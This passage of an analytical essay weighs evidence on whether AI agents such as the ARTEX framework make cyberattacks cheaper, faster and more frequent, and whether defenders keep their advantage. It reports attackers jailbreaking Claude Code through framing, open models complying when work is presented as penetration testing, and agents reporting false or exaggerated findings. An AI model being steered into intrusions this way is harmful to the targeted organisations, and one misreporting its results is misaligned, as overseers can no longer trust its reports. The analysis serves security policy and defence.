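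It is unclear how many customers the group got into. The FBI says the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one organisation's own section of a shared cloud service. Microsoft, quoted by Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, says the group used ARTEX to "reach" that many tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Tom's Hardware, in *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, interprets this as agents attempting to sign in at 2,250 tenants.

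The last reading fits the other evidence best. Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed, although it gained lasting privileged access, the kind administrators have, at "many organizations". On 11 October alone, Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed log-ins, and nearly 98% of the activity was responses from accounts locked after too many attempts. It is therefore safer to treat 2,250 as the number of organisations the group tried to break into than as the number it entered.

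The sign-in rate is also weak evidence about AI. Simple scripts could send thousands of log-in attempts a minute decades ago, and at 2,900 a minute the failed log-ins of 11 October would take less than forty minutes. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, finds the company's own data consistent with Microsoft's account and describes scripted tools that an operator steered. After a log-in worked, the AI probably made it faster to find out what the account could do and use it to get further.

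Microsoft's timings support this. In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI gives the same figure for ARTEX intrusions, but it cites the same source for that figure as for the ConnectWise attack, so the figure should not count as a second finding.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) gives more detail on how people and agents work together. It describes another group, which ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the group targeted more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days from 17 October, activity from one ARTEX server targeted organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence firms.

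CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine organisations and continued working inside them, and found password attacks against at least twelve more. Nine out of 200 is a success rate of less than 5%. The real number of break-ins may be higher, because CrowdStrike could confirm only those it had evidence of. No government or victim has publicly confirmed any of them. A low success rate is less reassuring when each attempt takes few resources, and the nine seem to have been valuable targets. The group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and also broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

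Claude did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* says that a Chinese state-linked group attacked about thirty organisations in September 2025 and that only a few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers used Claude Code and jailbroke it, wording their requests so that the model did what Anthropic had trained it to refuse. ChannelLife US reports that a person selected and ranked the targets, then handed control to the attack framework.

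The groups behind the thirty targets in 2025 and the 200 in 2026 were different, and the threshold for calling an organisation a target probably was too, so the increase does not mean that attackers became seven times as productive. The change in who could intervene is clearer. Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers, so it could see the misuse and ban the accounts. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, and no provider monitors someone who runs one on private hardware. The FBI says DeepSeek's cheaper models are the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX installations, because they are capable enough, cost little and show no sign of refusing when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

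Cairn is a framework broadly similar to ARTEX, and McCarthy and Ramati list it among several that attackers use. International Business Times UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that Cairn agents discovered a zero-day in medical imaging software in 11 minutes. The agents then used it to reach university servers and take full control.

ARTEX has reportedly done something similar. According to Bot Mutiny, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure said that an attack on its network in September 2026 used two zero-days and went from first entry to full control in 12 minutes. The agent sent more than 450,000 requests and wrote 2,500 scripts.

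Meyers told ABC News that AI tools have found no new types of vulnerability, and these two cases are consistent with that. The Cairn flaw belonged to a type specialists have known for decades. But a list of known flaws doesn't protect a defender against an unlisted one, even if its type is familiar.

### What the operator still supplies

In a wider review of attackers' use of AI, Microsoft found that people still set the objectives, choose the targets and decide when to deploy a tool. With ARTEX and similar tools, the operator also provides access to an AI model, computers and network connections to attack from, judgement when the agents need it, and some use for what the agents steal. A shortage of any of these could limit the number of attacks, but some are much scarcer than others.

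A criminal who would accept any victim has plenty of targets. A scan produces thousands of addresses, and the agent that abandoned Langflow chose its own next targets after a single prompt from a person, though it eventually failed because the systems it tried had sensible settings. The number of targets does limit spies, because there are few foreign ministries. But the 2025 campaign shows that choosing and ranking a few dozen organisations is a small part of the work.

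Judgement seems to matter more, although the evidence comes from skilled groups. The transcripts CrowdStrike recovered contain messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction", that directed the agents at particular points. To target a Greek government body, an operator gave the agents a file taken from a mail server in 2022. It contained old authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced, which let the agents pose as an administrator and read people's mail. The agents were able to use the keys, but the operator had the file and saw that it might still be valuable.

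An unsupervised agent can also make serious mistakes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an ARTEX agent published a fake AI model built to steal credentials from anyone who loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the operator's AI access key and database password to the internet. Researchers at the software company JFrog found no other victims. A competent operator would probably have tested the malware somewhere safer.

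However, one operator can direct many attacks at once if each needs human judgement only occasionally. CrowdStrike describes this as a change "from single intrusions to multiple simultaneous engagements directed by a human operator".

The number of people who can act as operators may also be growing. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks, and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that even his grandmother could use it. But the best-documented successes so far come from experienced groups. Storm-0940 and the group that CrowdStrike tracks had both been active since 2021, long before ARTEX existed. There is stronger evidence that a beginner can start an ARTEX attack than that many beginners finish one and profit from it.

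### Paying for the AI, or stealing it

Someone has to pay for the AI that an ARTEX attack uses. The 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents read in one intrusion would cost $140 at an invented price of ten cents per million tokens, and $4,200 at three dollars per million. A hundred such intrusions would cost $14,000 or $420,000. The lower bill would hardly slow down a criminal group, but the higher one could. Attackers also need network connections that defenders can't easily block. In the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati traced, the operator sent requests to a single target through more than 220 internet addresses, mostly from commercial services that route traffic through ordinary home connections.

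The operator also chooses the model. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the records of an attacker who used an agent called Hermes with DeepSeek to look for flaws and try exploits. The attacker used Claude Code only to test connections, and seems to have been comparing several AI products.

Some attackers have avoided paying for AI models by stealing access to them. An AI provider identifies a paying customer by an access key, a long string of characters that the customer's programs send with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Amazon reported on 13 November 2026 that groups with links to China were using ARTEX to steal large numbers of these keys. Greig's article on the FBI alert explains that the groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. Baba Aissa (2026) describes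 the same cycle in *Pirater pour survivre*.

Amazon's evidence came from decoy servers, which it sets up for attackers to break into so it can see what they try to do and how. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the agents looked for two kinds of program that companies use to connect their software to AI models and that often hold many keys. Decoys can't show how many real companies lost keys or how much the thieves used AI models with those keys, and little information about victims has appeared.

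This sort of theft doesn't require ARTEX. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who took 53 decoy credentials from decoy servers in six days, apparently with a single script. Within ten seconds of each theft, the script tried the credentials on the cheapest model on Amazon's AI service. Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to run programs at the owner's expense, and AI gives them another reason to do so.

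Stolen keys stop working when their owners notice the bill and cancel them, so a group that depends on them has to keep stealing. Still, the cycle weakens one premise of the argument that the balance would hold, which is that defenders have more money. An attacker who runs AI on a victim's account is spending the defender's money. Using stolen keys doesn't make ARTEX a self-propagating agent, because the keys only pay for the model. The tool itself runs on the operator's machines, and the attack stops if the operator shuts them down.

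### Turning a break-in into something useful

Someone still has to turn a successful intrusion into money. A ransomware gang has to contact the victim, negotiate and launder the payment. A thief with 67,000 people's details has to find a buyer or commit the fraud. This work can limit an attacker even if the tool does nearly everything else, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose one criminal works 2,000 hours a year. An attempted intrusion takes 50 hours by hand, one attempt in ten succeeds, and collecting the money from a success takes 100 hours. Each attempt then takes 60 hours on average, 50 for the intrusion and 10 for collecting the money.

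| Hours of the criminal's time per attempt | Attempts per year | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (by hand) | 33 | 3.3 |
| 10 (the tool does 80%) | 100 | 10 |
| 5 (the tool does 90%) | 133 | 13 |
| 0 (the tool does everything) | 200 | 20 |

If the tool does 90% of the work of breaking in, the criminal spends a tenth as long on that part of each attack but makes only four times as many attacks. Even a perfect tool would allow at most six times as many, because the criminal would then spend all their time collecting money. The time needed to collect money is a much better reason to think that an operator limits the number of attacks than the need to choose targets is.

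The limit is looser for an attacker who rarely succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, collecting would add an average of one hour per attempt, and a tool that did 90% of the other work would allow about eight and a half times as many attempts. A criminal can also hire people for this stage or sell the access to another gang, as many already do. AI may also take over part of the negotiating.

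Spies have to find what matters in the mail they steal, but they don't have to negotiate with anyone. Language models are good at reading and sorting large amounts of text, so the work of searching stolen mail may shrink as fast as the work of breaking in. An attacker who only wants to destroy data has nothing to collect or read afterwards, so the operator does little more than choose the victim and start the tool.

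## Whether attacks have become cheaper, faster and more frequent

The assumption that criminals attack when they expect to earn more than they spend can be made exact. Let p be the chance of success, Y the yield (what a success brings in) and C the cost of one attempt. The attack pays when

p × Y > C

Suppose an attack on the plumbing-parts wholesaler has a 1% chance of bringing in $20,000. It would earn $200 on average, so it would lose money if it took $5,000 of skilled labour but make money if it took $50 of computing. The lower cost makes the attack worth trying, even though the attacker is no better at getting in and the wholesaler's defences are no worse.

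By the same rule, a victim is worth attacking only if the yield is at least C/p. At a 1% chance of success, that minimum is $500,000 for an attacker who pays for labour and $5,000 for one who pays for computing. Collecting the money raises the second figure. If it takes $5,000 of someone's time after each success, it adds $50 to the average cost of an attempt, and the minimum becomes $10,000.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which simulates how attacking and defending strategies spread through a population, states the rule from the defender's side. If defences stop a share d of attacks, attacking no longer pays once

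d > 1 − C/Y

When each attack cost $5,000 and a successful one yielded $20,000, the wholesaler had to stop 75% of attacks to keep them from being profitable. At $50 per attack and the same yield, it has to stop 99.75%. It stops 99% in the example, so the lower cost has made attacking it profitable.

Irregular describes a fifty-person software company in a similar position. Expert attackers have left it alone because they had richer targets, not because it was well defended. Murphy and Stone add that cheap attacks matter most when many targets become available at once, such as when someone publishes a large batch of stolen passwords.

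### What an attempt costs

The best-known cost figures come from Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. The two companies built ten laboratory websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident at an organisation such as a bank or an airline. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the flaw and use it to retrieve a "flag", a unique string that proves the attack worked. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Six of these cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10, including failed runs.

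Fortune (2026) reports that AI did work for under $50 that would cost close to $100,000 if people did it. The second figure probably comes from bounties rather than labour costs, since the study lists bounties totalling $92,300 for eight of the original flaws. A bounty is what a company pays someone for reporting a flaw, and it reflects what the flaw could have cost the company more than how long it took to find. The labour saving is likely to be large, but much smaller than the two-thousandfold these figures imply.

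The AI costs also leave out building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying an operator. The flags also made the task easier, because finding one confirmed that the agent had succeeded. The researchers saw agents report false findings and exaggerate minor ones when there were no flags. When they pointed the agents at the whole domain instead of a single site, the agents found fewer flags and each cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still no more than about $10.

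The AI did worse in a real incident. Wiz had noticed suspicious activity at a customer and wanted to know how the attacker had got in. An agent that started from three known web directories made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and within five minutes found a management page that still had its default password. All this was in mid-to-late 2025, and the researchers note that later models did better.

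An attack that rarely works can still be cheap if each attempt costs little. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes measuring the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. In the notation above, this is C/p, and an attack pays when C/p is less than Y. In one test, a leading model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Both attacks would pay against a victim worth $20,000 to the attacker.

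Irregular limits this reasoning to attackers who have many possible victims and little to fear from failure. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't simply try a hundred times, because a failed attempt may alert the ministry and lead it to close the way in.

Attackers can also raise their chance of success by spending more on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, so each further gain cost more than the last, but the institute saw no plateau. In separate work with Irregular, UK AISI found that models since November 2025 can make good use of budgets ten to fifty times larger. A test with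 a small budget can therefore understate what a model could do for an attacker who spends more.

The cost of AI for a whole attack varies enormously. The laboratory prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which uses a language model to write the ransomware during the attack, used 23,000 tokens per run, costing about 70 cents. The planning agents in the ARTEX intrusion that CrowdStrike documented used 1.4 billion input tokens, about 60,000 times as many. Cheap computing raises the risk most for easy targets. Breaking into a foreign ministry may still cost thousands of dollars in AI use, but that would deter few governments.

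*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiment of its own, makes a broader argument from the same economics. It considers an attacker who wants money and has technical skill but lacks staff. Such an attacker has concentrated on popular programs, because building an exploit costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a hundred million. If AI makes exploits cheap to build, obscure and badly maintained programs become worth attacking as well.

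They also expect AI to raise the yield. Ransomware attackers have treated all victims alike because studying each one took too long. An AI agent could read a victim's documents and find what the victim would pay most to protect. If so, p × Y would rise while C fell.

Zhuo and colleagues respond to the objection that criminals may avoid tools that are unpredictable and often fail. They argue that phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing passwords with fake websites) were also unreliable at first, and criminals still made money with them. This is persuasive for attacks on many weak targets. But their claim that failures do not meaningfully limit such an attacker goes too far, as the locked accounts in the ConnectWise campaign show.

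### Whether AI creates new attackers

The number of attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this product to estimate how AI changes the volume of attacks. In its models, the volume falls for the most capable espionage groups. These are modelled results, not observations, but they show why the two factors need separate evidence. AI could add attackers without making existing ones busier, or the reverse.

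*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the clearest case of AI helping someone with little skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGates, which are gateways that guard company networks, in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second proof of identity, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices.

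The attacker used commercial AI models for much of the remaining work. The models wrote scripts to extract passwords and network maps from each device's settings, and a program to explore the networks behind the devices. They also produced step-by-step attack plans with estimated success rates. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach machines the attacker had not yet managed to break into. AWS writes that this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team.

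At several organisations the attacker copied the entire database of staff credentials and looked for the backup servers, as ransomware gangs do. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. According to the attack notes, services were patched, ports were closed, and one victim's key systems were "well-protected". When the AI's plan did not fit the situation, the attacker could not fix it and moved on to another victim.

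There were fewer victims than devices, because some organisations owned several of the 600, and AWS does not report that anyone paid a ransom. Trying common passwords on exposed log-in pages has never required much skill. AI seems to have made more difference after the log-in, where a beginner would once have been stuck. The case supports the cost-and-yield rule quite well, because the attacker made a great many attempts that took little effort and abandoned any target that would have taken more. It also shows that ordinary precautions still worked.

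A randomised trial can show what attackers would have managed without AI, which a single case can't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the British institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people below expert level a series of hacking challenges. Only half could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

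The measured benefits were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and trained participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The researchers divided 157 people by skill as well as by access to AI, so the groups were small. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

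Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic knowledge or encouragement to keep going. Refusals got in the way. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of this group had to ask at least three more times.

A few months later, the same researchers ran the challenges again without participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The attacker was Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. Claude Code's instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program hung.

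The contrast suggests that people were the weak point in the first trial. They had to understand each answer, carry it out and describe the result back to the chatbot, whereas an agent does all this itself. But the second study also used newer models, so the two studies do not show how much of the improvement came from each change. Neither study included a defender trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon, but that future tests need active defenders.

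*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed only one undergraduate, who had no hacking experience and used an AI framework on competition problems. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. This finding is useful for designing a course, but a study of one student provides little evidence about how many people could become attackers.

### How much time AI saves

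RAND's trial left out expert hackers, so the evidence on them comes mainly from real intrusions, and most of it is about speed. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), from Unit 42, describes an attacker whose AI agents broke into a company's network within hours. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agents took less than ten hours to do work that Unit 42 thinks would have taken people about two weeks. It adds that they used more than fifty known techniques and no zero-day, and that the attacker left the company an 80-page audit of its security.

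Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack but corrected itself the next day, because the attacker had demanded money without encrypting anything. The two-week figure for a human team is an estimate, as nobody watched one attack the same network. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the agents were at least 33 times as fast in calendar time. But a person working eight hours a day for ten days puts in only 80 hours, which makes the agents about eight times as fast in working time. The calendar comparison matters to a defender who has to notice the intrusion in time, while the working-time comparison is a better guide to how many more attacks the same people could carry out.

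Other investigators report similar savings. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, describes a case from the security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker needed 72 hours for an intrusion that would normally take weeks. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a criminal who had broken into a company's cloud account. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the criminal used AI to plan, build and run a campaign from that account in under six hours, and stole thousands of credentials belonging to others. The AI handled the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and kept changing the internet addresses the attack came from.

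These times include programming, which would once have taken an operator days before the first victim noticed anything. They probably come from some of the fastest cases, since security companies have little reason to write about an AI-assisted break-in that took weeks.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) analyses campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions to AI agents. In one comparison by Unit 42, AI entered a command every 1.4 seconds and people every 23.9 seconds. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* takes its headline from that comparison.

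A whole intrusion speeds up much less than that. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one case an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or about one every ten seconds. A person at the human pace would have needed a little over five hours, so the agent was between two and three times as fast, or somewhat more if it also repeated commands. In another campaign the agent ran just over 8,000 commands in 12 days, an average of one every two minutes. Agents work in bursts, and between them they wait for a scan to finish, the model to respond or the operator to come back.

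Attackers have also become quicker to use newly published flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that the average time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, CyberScoop reports. AI may be part of the reason, but the average could also have fallen because researchers noticed attacks sooner.

### Whether attacks and losses have risen

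If attacks are cheaper and faster, there should be more of them. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. It reported that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected attacks to grow. An open letter signed in late August by more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also treated the wave of AI attacks as still to come (*Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy*, Ars Technica, 2026). Unit 42, however, was already saying in August that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*).

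VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, and The Next Web concluded that exploitation had not followed the surge in discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that this is about the same rate as for flaws in general.

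However, the number of exploited flaws does not measure the number of attacks. A flaw is counted once whether attackers use it against one company or a hundred thousand. The FortiGate campaign would not have added to the count, because the attacker only guessed passwords. An attacker with one reliable method does not need a second, and may use AI to apply it to more victims. The count also stops in June, before ARTEX appeared.

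By November, security companies were describing a change in how attackers used AI. Faisal reports that Unit 42 had followed more than ten campaigns between July and September in which AI agents ran real break-ins, against targets that included governments, manufacturers and schools. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, says attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks with many agents.

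The September and November reports can both be right. ARTEX was only weeks old when Martin wrote, and its largest known campaigns came in October. Investigators also need time to find an intrusion, study it and publish. The reports differ in scope too, because Martin was writing about attacks of every kind, while Unit 42 and Google describe attacks that use AI agents. Those attacks could multiply without changing the total if existing attackers were just switching tools. Ten or so campaigns in three months are also few compared with all intrusions worldwide.

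Official figures are not yet enough to determine whether attacks have become cheaper, faster or more frequent, because there are no annual totals for 2026 and the older ones mainly provide a baseline. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) collects several of the older figures. Ransomware victims paid $813.55 million in 2024, and the FBI recorded $2.77 billion in losses that year from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.44 million in 2025.

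Such totals would also be slow to show the change that the cost-and-yield rule predicts. *Ransomware 3.0* cites an average ransomware payment of more than $2 million in 2025. About 400 payments of that size would account for the whole 2024 total. If AI made small firms worth attacking and 4,000 of them paid $20,000 each, the number of paying victims would be eleven times as high, but the total would grow by only $80 million, or 10%. That increase could easily pass for ordinary variation. Comparing the average payment with the total also raises a doubt about the average, which may come from a sample of unusually large victims.

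Security companies publish sooner and in more detail than governments. Their reports are good evidence that a method works against real organisations, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. Mandiant bases its annual report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. That number could rise because attacks increased, but also because Mandiant hired more investigators, won more customers or took longer over each case. For the same reason, a response firm having more work than it can handle only suggests that attacks have increased. Response firms' customers are also organisations that can afford their fees, while the rule predicts the largest increase among those that can't.

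Investigators also have to decide which attacks involved AI. Unit 42 could recognise its agents partly because they left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts. AWS learned much about the FortiGate attacker because they kept plans and stolen data on an unprotected server. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so careless ones are probably overrepresented among the known cases, and the true number of cases is higher by an unknown amount. A rise in the count may also reflect only better detection, as with other counts of attacks.

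Commercial interest is another reason for caution, because it affects which cases companies publicise and how they describe them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived and presents a Google product that defends against them. Commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, however. Mandiant's and AWS's investigators see evidence that outsiders can't, and AWS's main advice after the FortiGate campaign was to take ordinary precautions.

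Counting "AI attacks" may soon stop being useful. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, the number of successful attacks per thousand organisations of a given size, whatever tools the attackers used, is the better measure. Insurers are well placed to track this because they know how many policies they have sold and how many claims they pay, but their figures would miss the many small firms that have no insurance.

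## Money, skilled people and access to the strongest models

Defenders as a group have far more money than criminals. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast by the research company Gartner that organisations would spend $213 billion on security in 2025. That is more than 250 times the roughly $814 million that ransomware gangs collected in 2024. Even the FBI's record total for all internet crime, more than $20 billion, is only about a tenth of the forecast.

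However, criminal income is a poor measure of what attackers can spend or destroy. These totals leave out the government budgets that fund state services. An attack can also do great damage while earning little. Murphy and Stone report that the 2017 WannaCry worm, which investigators attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses, while victims paid about $250,000 in ransom.

A large security budget can also be a sign that defence is expensive. In the ratio A/D, D is what defenders must spend to keep attackers out. If D is high, attackers have forced everyone else to spend part of the $213 billion.

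### Thin protection from a large total

Defenders have to divide their money among all organisations and all the systems in each one, while an attacker can choose where to concentrate theirs. Suppose a company has 2,000 systems and spends $4 million a year on security, or $2,000 per system. An attacker with $20,000 can spend all of it on one system. On that system, the attacker outspends the company ten to one, even though the company's total budget is 200 times larger.

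A company can do better than this by spending on measures that protect every system at once. It might spend $3 million of its budget on a team that watches the whole network and on a second proof of identity for every log-in. The attacker then has to get past those measures wherever the attack starts, and the company has to divide only the remaining $1 million among its systems. But a flaw in a shared defence can expose everything behind it. The ConnectWise attackers looked for this kind of opening, since one backup service had standing access to many customers' accounts.

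Security spending also varies widely between companies. Murphy and Stone note that some of what the largest firms spend helps others, such as people who use Apple's devices and companies that run their services on Google's computers. But those companies usually also have their own software, which they must protect themselves.

### Why some organisations spend so little

Murphy and Stone suggest that trailing-edge organisations spend little because they expect little damage. An invented example shows how this can be reasonable. If the plumbing-parts wholesaler has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss is $5,000 a year, and a $15,000 security programme looks like a waste. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $50,000 a year and the programme is well worth buying. But the wholesaler can't easily tell that the chance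 has risen until attackers hit it or a similar firm.

They expect AI to raise the chance in several ways. An operator can leave more of each attack to the AI, people with less training can attack, and investigators have fewer clues to the culprit. AI also shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use. One of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the published descriptions and the software's public record of changes. Matching the best companies' current security practices may therefore not be enough, because those practices assume slower attackers.

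Their evidence that many organisations neglect security comes partly from surveys. Besides the British figures on updates and training, they cite an industry survey in which fewer than half of companies believed they were avoiding major incidents. They also cite research showing that companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

Their most detailed case is the credit-reporting company Equifax. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free program for building websites, announced a serious flaw. The American government warned Equifax, which patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through that application on 13 May and copied records on roughly 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed about eleven weeks later.

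Equifax had enough money, a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits. Years earlier, one of those audits had found eight deficiencies in how the company installed patches, and had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of all its systems. Equifax did neither in time. Two executives shared responsibility for security and operations, and their teams communicated badly. The argument that the balance would hold rests on the assumption that defenders will spend their money on the right things and finish the work, and their wealth helps only if they do both.

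Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders too. A program that catalogues every machine on a network might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so each company has to pay to adapt and maintain such a program. AI that reviews code is easier to adopt, because programmers everywhere want it and it only has to handle a limited number of programming languages. The wholesaler would benefit indirectly, when its suppliers release better software.

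They also argue against a small firm waiting until attacks become common before it spends. If many firms waited, they would all try to hire at the same time, and there are already too few specialists. Improvements can also take years. Equifax had been working on a modernisation plan for two years before the break-in and had missed several of its main objectives. In the meantime, much of the damage would fall on customers whose data was stolen, and companies rarely have to compensate them in full.

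They concluded in August 2025 that these organisations will soon face many more attacks, and that better defensive AI will do little to change this. They make a stronger case for the neglect than for the increase in attacks. Equifax shows how a company can miss a patch, but its attackers were Chinese state hackers pursuing an unusually valuable target. The case therefore doesn't show that cheaper attacks lead criminals to target obscure firms. The FortiGate campaign of early 2026, in which an attacker with little skill took whatever was badly protected, is better evidence for that. But nobody has yet measured a rise in successful attacks on small firms in general.

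### Which side was shorter of skill

Both sides lack skilled people. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn's finding of a major shortage of security professionals across all industries and cite forecasts that it will grow. Small organisations, some of which run water or power systems, also can't afford specialists.

Criminal groups recruit much as companies do. Researchers who studied the internal operations of Conti, a ransomware gang, found that it advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. Murphy and Stone infer that the gang could have carried out more attacks with more staff. Criminals also compete for staff with software companies, which pay well for many of the same skills without the risk of prison, so crime attracts more skilled people in countries with few such jobs. Research cited by Murphy and Stone found that people who look for security flaws stay relevant for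 only about three years on average.

States have the same problem on a larger scale. Many experts expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to begin with a devastating wave of cyberattacks, but the actual attacks had only a modest effect. One reason, according to CNAS, is that a sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour.

Whether AI helps the side with fewer skilled people depends on whether it multiplies skill or replaces it. In this invented example, a criminal gang has 5 specialists, a bank has 50 and the wholesaler has none. The figures below are the amount of work each can get done, measured in specialists.

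| | Gang | Bank | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| A tool that triples what each specialist can do | 15 | 150 | 0 |
| A tool that does the work of 100 specialists | 105 | 150 | 100, or 0 if nobody there uses it |

The bank keeps its ten-to-one advantage over the gang if a tool multiplies skill, but the advantage falls to less than one and a half to one if the tool replaces skill. The wholesaler has the most to gain from a tool that replaces skill, since it starts with nothing, but only if somebody there installs it and acts on the results. The gang will certainly use it, because breaking into computers is its whole business.

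The evidence from 2026 falls between these two kinds. The groups with the best-documented ARTEX successes had years of experience, which suggests that the tool multiplied skill they already had. But Claude Code solved Sperisen and colleagues' laboratory challenges with no real security knowledge in its instructions. There are also signs that one person can now do what used to take a team. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays a Reuters report that a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents, running on DeepSeek and Claude Code, targeted more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks. They got into more than 100, although it is unclear how much data they took.

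Replacing skill also helps defenders less than the table suggests, because they are often held back by tasks other than finding flaws, such as persuading a manager to shut down a working system for an evening or finding out who owns an old server. Attackers don't have to do these tasks. As tools improve, defenders' advantage in skilled people will probably protect them less and less, even if they continue to employ more of them than attackers do.

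### The price of running a strong model

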